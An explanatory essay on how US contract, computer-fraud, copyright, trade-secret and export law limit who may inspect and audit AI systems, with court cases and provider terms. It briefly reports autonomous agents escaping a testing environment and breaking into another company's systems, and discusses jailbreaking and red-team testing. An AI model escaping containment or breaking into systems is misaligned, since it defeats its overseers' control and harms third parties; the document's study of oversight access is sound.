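# How laws written for other technologies decide who may inspect AI systems

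## What it takes to inspect an AI system, and the older laws it meets

Inspection of an AI system means any examination of it by outsiders: sending it questions, collecting its answers, reading its code, data or records, or publishing the findings. Academics, journalists, advocacy groups, consultancies and government institutes all do this because the people who built the system have a stake in the result. Outside accountants examine a company's books for much the same reason. In the United States, few of the rules on what these outsiders may do come from laws about AI. Most come from the contracts that people accept when they open an online account, and from laws that legislators and judges developed mainly to deal with computer break-ins, digital piracy, commercial spying and the export of military technology.

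### Who inspects, and how far in they can see

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems at 24 organisations, including large technology firms, universities, government agencies, non-profit newsrooms, and law and consulting firms. It distinguishes internal audits, which companies run on their own systems with good access, from external audits, which journalists, civil society groups, lawyers and regulators run with much less. Only external audits count as inspection. Early external studies of facial recognition and criminal risk scores contributed to public campaigns, and some of the companies changed their products.

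How much an inspector can learn about an AI system depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives an evaluator full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training that make it behave as it does), and the ability to retrain it and see what changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) found that recent audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes such access as typical of third-party evaluations.

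Investigators with a public duty to inspect an AI system often have the least access to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical white-box investigator as the model's owner. A business that runs another company's model has grey-box access, though that term seems to have no settled meaning. The business has its own logs, the standing instructions it gave the model and a trace of the model's actions, but not the weights. The typical black-box investigator is a regulator or response team that arrives after an accident and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see more.

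### From typing a question to reading the weights

The simplest way to inspect an AI system is to ask it a question and record the answer. A person can do this in a chat window, or a program can do it through an API, a channel developers provide for software to send requests. Either way, the inspector usually needs an account, and opening one means accepting a contract.

A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot treats people differently often needs more than one account, because they have to appear as different people. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried this with chatbots that give health information. They built simulated users who differed in location, browsing context, expressed beliefs and social circumstances. They also adapted questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into multi-turn conversations, because a model may start flattering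 its user only after some pushback. The companies did not disclose whether cookies, past conversations or subscription tier affected the answers, and the team could not always return to a clean session, so nobody outside the companies could tell why two simulated users got different replies.

Comparing groups of users takes so many conversations that they have to be automated. When the team tried this, it also ran into terms of service, rate limits and bot-detection software. A provider that objects may close the account, block the IP address, send a lawyer's letter or sue. The API is easier to automate, but it may leave out the consumer product's memory, cookies and safety filters, which the team wanted to study. Gorijavolu and colleagues describe obstacles but report no measurements, so their paper is better evidence of what such a test requires than of how often tests fail.

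Inspectors can examine software differently when it is stored on a device they own. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*. The engineer first obtains the firmware, the compiled code that runs the device, from a published update or the device's memory chip. The engineer then uses software tools to make the code readable and checks guesses about it against the running device. Encryption slows this process but does not rule it out, because the device has to decrypt its own code to run it, so the key must be somewhere inside. The engineer can use the same steps to reach an AI model stored on the device.

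Looking inside a consumer product used to take rare skill and weeks of patience, but it no longer does. On SRE-Bench, a test that gives AI systems standard tools and unfamiliar programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the problems. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program, even though it refused some of the tasks. In late 2026, someone inspecting a consumer product is more likely to lack legal permission than expertise.

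Outsiders can lawfully inspect weights, logs and training records kept on a developer's own computers only if the developer invites them or they have a legal power to demand access. Developers do invite contracted evaluators and government institutes, on terms the developers set. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access after an accident can be even more limited. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model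 involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Expert witnesses in lawsuits can also inspect AI systems, using records obtained through a court. Court procedure can block this access too. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a case in which the plaintiffs lost their independent expert partly because they had earlier told the court they would not use him. Such witnesses are hard to replace because few people have the necessary skills.

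Goyal and colleagues found in simulations that the kind of access that helps an auditor most depends on what the auditor is checking. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their computing capacity. Extra queries and computing capacity helped more than internal access when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to some other input. Both experiments used small classifiers built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to commercial systems. The pattern still matters for the law, because a rule against bulk collection most hinders the study of discrimination, while a rule that keeps a model's internals secret most hinders the detection of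 cheating.

The last step is publication. Reporting a fault only to the developer helps the developer, but others can act on the finding only if someone publishes it.

### Five bodies of law and what they were for

To punish people who break into computers, Congress passed its first computer crime statute in 1984 and rewrote much of it as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, writes that many accounts trace the law's origins to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by dialling into a military computer. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), was also concerned about a real group of teenagers, the 414 Gang, who had broken into the computers of a New York cancer hospital and could have altered patients' radiation doses. The committee also wanted to stop people from trading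 other people's passwords on electronic bulletin boards. It rejected a suggestion to write the most sweeping federal statute possible, and it narrowed one offence partly because two senators were worried about its effect on government whistleblowers.

This 1984 act now affects who may inspect AI systems, though it was written for other technologies. In 1996, the Senate Judiciary Committee recalled that one of its purposes was to spare prosecutors from stretching laws designed for other offences to cover computer crime.

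Congress passed Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to combat digital piracy. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued in *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998) that copyright owners would hesitate to put their works online without some assurance against "massive piracy". Section 1201 made it unlawful to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, and the committee likened tools for doing so to tools for breaking into houses. The committee also wanted software developers to remain free to take programs apart to make compatible ones.

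Trade secret law is older. American state courts developed it in the mid-nineteenth century from rules on breach of confidence and unfair competition, to protect businesses from disloyal employees and thieving rivals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2016). A model statute for the states followed in 1979, and Congress made economic espionage a federal crime in 1996. When Congress added a federal right to sue in 2016, the concern was still commercial theft. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), cited an estimate that such theft cost the American economy over $300 billion a year.

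Modern American export law dates from the Export Control Act of 1949, which Congress passed to keep goods of military value from the Soviet bloc. Export law later expanded to cover technical knowledge and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

Online contracts rest on contract law, which is centuries older than computers and was not written for any particular technology. American courts began to enforce mass-market software licences in the 1990s, and website owners later used their terms to keep out scrapers, programs that copy web pages automatically. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists typical clauses, such as "no bots" and "no credential sharing", which now apply to AI agents as readily as they did to scrapers. A researcher's testing script is also a bot, so a "no bots" clause would cover it too.

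### Accidental governance

Accidental governance is control over AI oversight through a law whose makers were addressing a different technology or problem. Three questions test for it:

1. What did the makers say they were addressing?
2. What do the words of the law cover?
3. What does the law now do to people who inspect AI systems?

A law governs the examination of AI by accident when its makers wanted to prevent something unrelated, its wording is broad enough to cover such examination, and it has a real effect on it. A mismatch is the gap between what the makers wanted to prevent and what their words permit or forbid.

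Section 1201 clearly qualifies. Its drafters discussed movies, music and software on the early internet, but the text covers any technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and copyright law treats computer programs as literary works. A researcher who unlocks a device she owns to study its software may therefore break the law even if she infringes no copyright. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also qualifies, though less clearly on the third question. Mandel and colleagues don't consider it a major obstacle to work on one's own device, but they think it may constrain automated testing of online services.

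Trade secret law is a harder case, because the senators who worked on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 did consider disclosure in the public interest. They considered whistleblowers and reporters, but not auditors of AI. They protected people who reveal a secret in confidence to law enforcement to report a suspected crime, and their committee recorded that the act should not restrict the press's First Amendment protections.

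The test is hard to apply to contracts for a different reason. Judges were not thinking about AI when they developed the general rule that people must keep their agreements, but the company that writes a particular clause may well be. Mandel and colleagues point to a section of Adobe's terms whose title names both reverse engineering and artificial intelligence, so Adobe was deliberately applying the general rule to AI.

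By contrast, California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Its drafters were addressing AI, its text names AI, and its effects fall on AI oversight, so it doesn't meet any part of the test. It still has gaps. As Goyal and colleagues observe, the Hugging Face breach triggered no duty to report, because the definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. But legislators were considering AI when they chose that threshold, and anyone who thinks it is too high can tell them so. Nobody in the Congress of 1998 weighed the interests of people who test AI models, so there is no such choice to dispute.

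Whether a law's effect is accidental is also a matter of degree, because officials can notice an unplanned effect and decide to keep it. In 2020 Regan Smith, then general counsel of the US Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee about the Office's study of section 1201. Smith acknowledged in *Statement of Regan A. Smith* (2020) that the spread of software into cars, refrigerators and medical devices had raised concerns about the section's "unintended reach". Some participants in the study wanted the section to forbid breaking a lock only where doing so had some connection with copyright infringement. The Office recommended against this change, reasoning that Congress had meant to create a separate right to control access, and proposed narrower adjustments. From then on, the section's effect on household devices was at least partly deliberate. The effects of section 1201 and the other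 four bodies of law on AI inspectors can also become partly deliberate, once a court or agency has heard the inspectors' case and left the rule unchanged.

### Which activity meets which law

An entry in the table means that an inspector should expect a legal question, not that she has broken the law. The comparison by Mandel and colleagues covers every column except export law. In it, legal risk is generally lowest for people who work on their own devices with general-purpose tools, and grows with automation and with distance from the machine.

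| Activity | Online contract | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 | Trade secret law | Export law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying by hand | If the terms bar the test | Unlikely | Only if the tester defeats a lock | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Creating test accounts | If the terms bar false or multiple accounts | Possible, above all with a borrowed login | Only if the tester defeats a lock | Unlikely | Unlikely |
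| Collecting outputs in bulk | Likely; bans on automated access are common | Possible, above all behind a login | Possible, if the tester gets round a technical barrier | Possible, if outputs expose hidden data or design | Unlikely |
| Examining a model on one's own device | If the licence bars reverse engineering | Unlikely | Likely, if a lock guards the software | Unlikely; reverse engineering is lawful here | Unlikely for goods on general sale |
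| Reading a developer's weights, logs or training records | Likely, through a confidentiality agreement | Only without permission | Only if the reader defeats a lock | Likely; the main obstacle | Possible, if a foreign national sees controlled material |
| Publishing results | If the terms or a confidentiality agreement restrict it | Unlikely | Possible, if the publication includes a lock-breaking tool | Possible, if the information came from theft or a breach of confidence | Possible, for controlled technical detail |

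## Terms of service: what the contract forbids and whether it binds

Anyone who wants to test a chatbot usually has to accept the provider's terms of service first. The terms normally include a usage policy, which lists things users may not do. The provider writes both and can change them later, and a user who dislikes a change can only stop using the product.

### The clauses that catch inspection

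OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern individual ChatGPT accounts, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) govern individual use of Claude. Everyone who uses Claude, including businesses, must also follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas. Together, these contracts affect every step of an outside test.

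| What the inspector does | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the product apart | No attempt to "reverse engineer, decompile or discover" its code or components, unless the law protects the attempt | No attempt to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" it, unless the law protects the attempt |
| Collects answers with a script | Users may not "programmatically extract data or Output" | No access "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or permission |
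| Tries to make the model misbehave | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" without prior authorization |
| Opens test accounts | Users must register with "accurate and complete information" | Users must give "correct, current, and complete" details, and may not open several accounts "to avoid detection" |
| Trains a model on the answers | No use of outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | No use of outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorization |
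| Publishes the findings | No express ban on publishing test results, but a separate publication policy applies | No express ban, but no conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms" |

Researchers can avoid the ban on scripts by using a company's API. Anthropic allows automated access through its API, and OpenAI gives API customers a separate business contract. But the API may lack features of the consumer chatbot, so the version researchers are allowed to automate can differ from the one the public uses.

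The rules on accounts allow more than they first appear to. A researcher who registers under her own name and then tells the chatbot that she is a retired farmer has not given false registration details, but she would have if she had opened ten accounts under invented names. Anthropic's rule on multiple accounts depends on their purpose, such as avoiding detection or getting around safeguards, so using several accounts registered truthfully to compare answers would not clearly break it.

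Safety testers often need to produce a forbidden output to show that a safeguard fails. Anthropic lets people jailbreak its models (use prompts that get round the safeguards) only if they ask first. OpenAI's terms contain no exception for research, although some companies promise in separate documents not to pursue researchers who follow set rules.

Software companies have sometimes used contracts to suppress test results. Oracle began forbidding customers to publish benchmarks of its database after David DeWitt, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, reported poor results for it in the early 1980s. Congress has since voided some gag clauses in consumer contracts. Read literally, Anthropic's clause on reputational harm could cover an accurate report that Claude discriminates, although the clause does not mention benchmarks and a court might well read it more narrowly.

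European users accept similar bans. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also forbid reverse engineering only as far as local law allows, and European law limits such bans to some extent. The European Union's Software Directive of 2009 gives anyone entitled to use a copy of a program the right to observe, study and test how it works while running it, and voids contract terms that remove that right. Britain has an equivalent rule. The right depends on having a copy, so it helps someone who examines software on a device more than someone who sends questions to a remote server.

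### Losing the account

A provider can close an account without going to court. OpenAI reserves the right to do so if it decides that a user has broken the terms, or that their use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation before it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

The user can appeal, but to the same company. After that, an OpenAI customer must normally take the dispute to private arbitration or a small claims court, unless she opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. OpenAI caps its liability to her at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. Either side may still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service, which is more useful to OpenAI than to her.

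American courts have given little help to people who lose social media accounts. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against a Canadian news site that had sued Meta for breach of contract after losing its Facebook page. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the judges treated Meta as a publisher, which brought it under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from many claims over other people's content. The ruling may not apply to an AI company that shuts out a tester, because the company is less clearly choosing what to publish.

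Researchers have lost accounts at AI companies too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had helped show that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on his credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that it would "come find You and collect that money from You" if a user's knowing infringement cost it anything.

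A suspended researcher may lose an account they also need for other work. Longpre and colleagues heard of people who chose milder tests for this reason, or shared findings only with close contacts. Many preferred to test Meta's Llama models, whose weights they could download and run without an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who were also campaigning for legal protection, so it could exaggerate the deterrent. It could as easily understate it, because it leaves out people who avoided such research altogether.

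The same paper compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the team found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic has since added one. It has also created programmes that let people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for looser safeguards. But Anthropic still requires permission to jailbreak its models, and OpenAI still forbids users from bypassing safety measures.

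An older case at New York University shows how much a company can do just by suspending accounts. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the team stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to Facebook's research tools, which they had also used to study misinformation.

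Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that the company was following a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The concern had a precedent in Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data in the 2016 election from an app built by an academic. The researchers replied that the people were advertisers, whose names were already public. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order did not stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research, but the letter did not oblige Facebook to restore anything. Facebook never sued, so it never had to defend its reading of its terms before a judge.

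### What a provider would have to prove in court

A provider that wants damages, or an injunction against an inspector who has already stopped using its service, needs a contract that a court will enforce. Breach of contract is a civil matter, and whether it can also be a crime depends on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Henderson and Lemley (2024) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that, as of late 2024, no AI developer had sought damages or an injunction for breach of its terms. They doubt that the cost of suing explains this, because the companies are among the largest in the world, and think the reason is that the legal case is weak.

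The provider first has to show that the inspector agreed to the terms. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* describes a ruling that LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, could not hold users to its terms because the design of its websites had prevented "mutual assent".

Two scraping cases before the same California trial judge, Edward Chen, show how much an account can matter. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, which many people remember as the winner. But later that year Chen ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and by having contractors use false profiles. He left some of hiQ's defences for trial, but the company settled, accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping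 LinkedIn.

In January 2024 Chen ruled the other way in *Meta v. Bright Data*. Bright Data, which sells scraping services, had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta could not show that Bright Data had collected data while logged in. Chen read Meta's terms as covering what people do as users, which does not include reading public pages while logged out.

People who inspect AI systems are usually closer to hiQ's position. Longpre and colleagues point out that the leading models require accounts and their answers are not public, so an inspector can rarely collect them while logged out.

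Henderson and Lemley's main argument assumes that the inspector has clicked "I agree". A copyright licence lets someone do what copyright would otherwise forbid, so a company with no copyright has nothing to license. They argue that under current law AI companies probably cannot hold copyright in what their models produce. OpenAI and Anthropic both give users whatever rights they have in outputs, "if any". It is less certain whether copyright protects model weights, but Henderson and Lemley think courts could treat them as purely functional, like a procedure, which copyright does not protect. This matters most for models that people download under a licence, because without copyright the company can rely only on an ordinary contract.

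Copyright law may also override that contract. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act displaces, or "preempts," state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright. Contract law is state law, so a contract's ban on copying may be unenforceable if it creates an equivalent right. To decide, many courts check whether the contract claim requires an "extra element" that a copyright claim does not.

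Appeals courts disagree about whether copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings on a CD-ROM, even on the assumption that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who accept it. In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court held that Genius was in substance claiming a right against copying, which is a matter for copyright law. A researcher accused of breaching such terms may therefore have a better defence in New York than in Chicago.

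In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied preemption more broadly. X, formerly Twitter, sued to stop Bright Data from copying public posts and selling tools for doing so, while X sold its own tools for the same purpose. Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint in May 2024. X's users owned the posts, and X had only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup decided that X could not use state law to create a private copyright system, partly because it would restrict facts that Congress had left free for everyone. Courthouse News also quotes his view that scraping tools are "not inherently fraudulent".

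Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024), a law firm's commentary, calls the decision arguably a significant departure from the "extra element" cases. It notes that a company with stronger rights in the material might have done better. That distinction could be a problem for AI developers, because if Henderson and Lemley are right, developers have even weaker rights in their outputs than X had in its users' posts. The decision is one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts.

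Preemption also protects some kinds of inspection better than others. Alsup separated X's claims about copying from its claims about access, and he left open the possibility that X could sue a scraper who got non-public data by fraud and damaged its systems. An inspector who has only saved and analysed a model's answers can argue that the provider is claiming a right over copying. That argument is weaker for an inspector who gave a false name or got around a rate limit, because the provider can say that she broke a promise about her conduct. The argument may also fail for reverse engineering, because in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) the Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, enforced a software licence that banned the practice.

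In Europe, a lack of copyright can leave the author of a contract freer to set its terms, whereas in the United States it can weaken the contract. In a 2015 case, the airline Ryanair wanted to stop a price-comparison site from taking flight data from its website. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the special European right in databases protected the data, the directive on databases did not limit what Ryanair could demand by contract.

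Terms of service also do not bind people who never accepted them. If a researcher posts a collection of chatbot answers online, anyone can analyse it, and Henderson and Lemley argue that even a competitor could train a model on it. The researcher who posted it is still bound by any terms she accepted. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, also forbid customers to "support any third party's attempt" to build a competing product or reverse engineer the service.

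A provider that meets all these requirements must still show that the breach caused a loss the law will compensate. X failed on this point when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had used automated tools to collect posts for reports on hate speech. X complained that the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. Breyer would not let it use a contract claim to recover losses that came from advertisers' reactions to the reports.

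Civil liberties groups had urged him to rule this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* summarises their argument that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism. They supported CCDH again when X appealed, in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024). At the hearing in autumn 2026, the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed inclined to agree. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

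If the ruling stands, a provider would struggle to use a clause on reputational harm to collect damages from an inspector who publishes an accurate but embarrassing report about its AI model. It could still seek the cost of extra load on its servers, or an order to stop further testing. Anthropic's consumer terms also require users to cover the company's losses and legal fees if it alleges that they broke the contract. Even a weak claim can therefore frighten a researcher whose university will not pay for a lawyer.

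### The drive against distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a rival can use it to copy abilities that were expensive to build. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

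To a provider, an audit for discrimination can look very similar to mass querying by a rival. It may involve thousands of nearly identical prompts, sent by a script and perhaps from several accounts. Auditors cannot just ask fewer questions to avoid suspicion, because extra queries helped this kind of audit in Goyal and colleagues' simulations. Providers have also begun to check who their customers are. In April 2025 OpenAI started asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some models through the API, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for rivals to open thousands of accounts and for researchers to compare how a model treats different customers.

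When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, and sent warnings to users who tried to extract it. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, received one and complained that it got in the way of his safety testing.

The wording of the bans matters even to researchers who do not want to build a rival chatbot. Someone with 100,000 answers to sort will often train a small model, called a classifier, to separate refusals from replies. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, in wording from 2023, allow customers to train classifiers on outputs if they do not distribute the classifiers. A later OpenAI services agreement also bans competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". A researcher who publishes her classifier so that others can check her work loses the protection of the older wording and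 has to argue that the classifier does not compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's Usage Policy is stricter because it requires permission to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, whether or not the model competes.

Competitors can also be inspectors. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API, and *Wired* reported that Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of using Anthropic's coding tool in breach of the ban on building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. It therefore accepted that a rival could have a good reason to test Claude, but it would decide which uses qualified.

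Henderson and Lemley think that clauses against competition are even harder to enforce in court than clauses against harmful use, because antitrust law and rules against the misuse of intellectual property may also defeat them. This does little to help a researcher whose bulk queries resemble distillation, because the provider is likely to suspend her account rather than sue.

### Why providers want these terms

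Providers use the same clauses against people who intend harm. OpenAI has found foreign governments' influence campaigns on its systems, and people have modified openly available image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Henderson and Lemley, who are sceptical of the terms, accept that companies have few other ways to prevent misuse. Technical safeguards are easy to get round, and some harmful requests look exactly like innocent ones. For example, a fraudster and an honest employee might ask for the same business email. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot reliably prevent harmful changes to them.

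Some lawmakers also rely on these contracts being binding. Under California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, developers must put hidden markers in AI-generated content and require licensees, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add them. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

Misuse is a good reason to let providers close accounts quickly, but a weaker reason to let them sue researchers. Providers seem hardly to have needed contract claims so far, even against abusers. Henderson and Lemley point out that people who made sexual images with Stable Diffusion had plainly broken its licence, yet no developer had sued them. San Francisco's city attorney was the one to go to court over websites that offered such images. When Microsoft sued a group in December 2024 for using stolen customer credentials to get harmful images past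 its safeguards, it relied mainly on federal statutes, including those on computer fraud and copyright. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are bad and ban them directly.

Providers can't easily distinguish testers from attackers, because both may type the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues propose judging them by what they do afterwards, so that researchers would keep their protection only if they obeyed the law, respected privacy and reported flaws responsibly. Providers would still have to decide what to do while the suspicious prompts are arriving. Requiring permission in advance, as Anthropic does for jailbreaking, solves that problem but lets the company choose who tests its product. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its access programmes,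 and some outsiders who applied never heard back. The US Copyright Office has concluded that providers' terms hinder research into bias and other harmful outputs more than the ban on breaking digital locks does.

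## Computer fraud law: when testing counts as unauthorized access

A researcher who breaks a provider's terms of service can lose her account and, less often, be sued. She commits a crime only if her conduct also violates a statute, and the one that has worried researchers most is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. For years, some American courts read the Act so broadly that breaking a website's rules could be enough to violate it. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act's scope in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and left open several questions that now matter to anyone who tests one.

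### What the Act forbids

The main risk to inspectors comes from section 1030(a)(2), which makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and so obtain information from a "protected computer". In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues report that courts count any internet-connected computer as protected. A chatbot's answer is information, so a case against a tester would usually depend on whether she had authorization.

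Someone who breaks into a computer she has no permission to use acts without authorization. Someone who has permission to use a computer exceeds her authorized access if she obtains information in it that she is "not entitled so to obtain". A tester with her own chatbot account normally has permission to use the computer, so the second rule is the one that applies to her.

The Act also punishes damage, meaning harm to the "integrity or availability" of data or software, such as corrupting files or knocking a service offline. The U.S. Code (2014) lists three such offences. Anyone, with or without an account, commits the first by sending code or commands in order to cause damage. The other two apply only to people who had no authorization to enter. One covers damage they cause recklessly, and the other covers any damage they cause that also leads to loss. An account holder whose test accidentally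 crashes a server therefore commits none of the three.

Maximum penalties range from a year in prison for simple trespass to life if intentional damage causes a death, according to the Congressional Research Service. The one-year maximum for obtaining information rises to five years if the person acted for private gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Attempts are also punishable.

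Companies can also sue under the Act, though most have to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. That threshold may be easy to meet. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit counted the time Facebook's staff had spent investigating, and a few engineers could use up $5,000 in days. But the Supreme Court has since described loss under the Act in terms of technological harms, such as corrupted files. Judge Breyer relied on that description in 2024 when he dismissed X's computer fraud claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. X had spent money on an internal investigation, but nobody had harmed its systems. A provider whose only expense was the cost of investigating a tester might fail for the same reason.

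States have their own computer crime laws. California's defines access more broadly than the federal Act does and has no $5,000 threshold, so a company that cannot sue under the federal Act may still try to sue under California's law.

### How the courts narrowed it

By 2020 the federal appeals courts had split four to three over what it means to exceed authorized access. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits held that it included using a computer for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking a policy or agreement. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits required more, which in practice meant bypassing a technical barrier. A test that only broke a policy could therefore be a federal crime in Texas but lawful in California.

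Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms ranked candidates differently by race or sex. The sites' terms banned false profiles, and the researchers feared prosecution. In 2016, before running the tests, they sued the government to settle the matter, together with Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and others.

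*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) quotes the court's 2018 finding that the researchers had a First Amendment interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites". In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Judge John Bates avoided the constitutional question by holding that their plan would not violate the Act. He reasoned that a person lacks authorization only if she bypasses a barrier, such as a password prompt, that checks whether she has a right to the information, so breaking a consumer website's terms is not enough. The holding favored the researchers, but Bates then dismissed the case as moot, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

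The Supreme Court took up the question a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence plate database for money in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the Act. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to that person. The person's motive is irrelevant. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", because a person either can or cannot enter the system or a given part of it.

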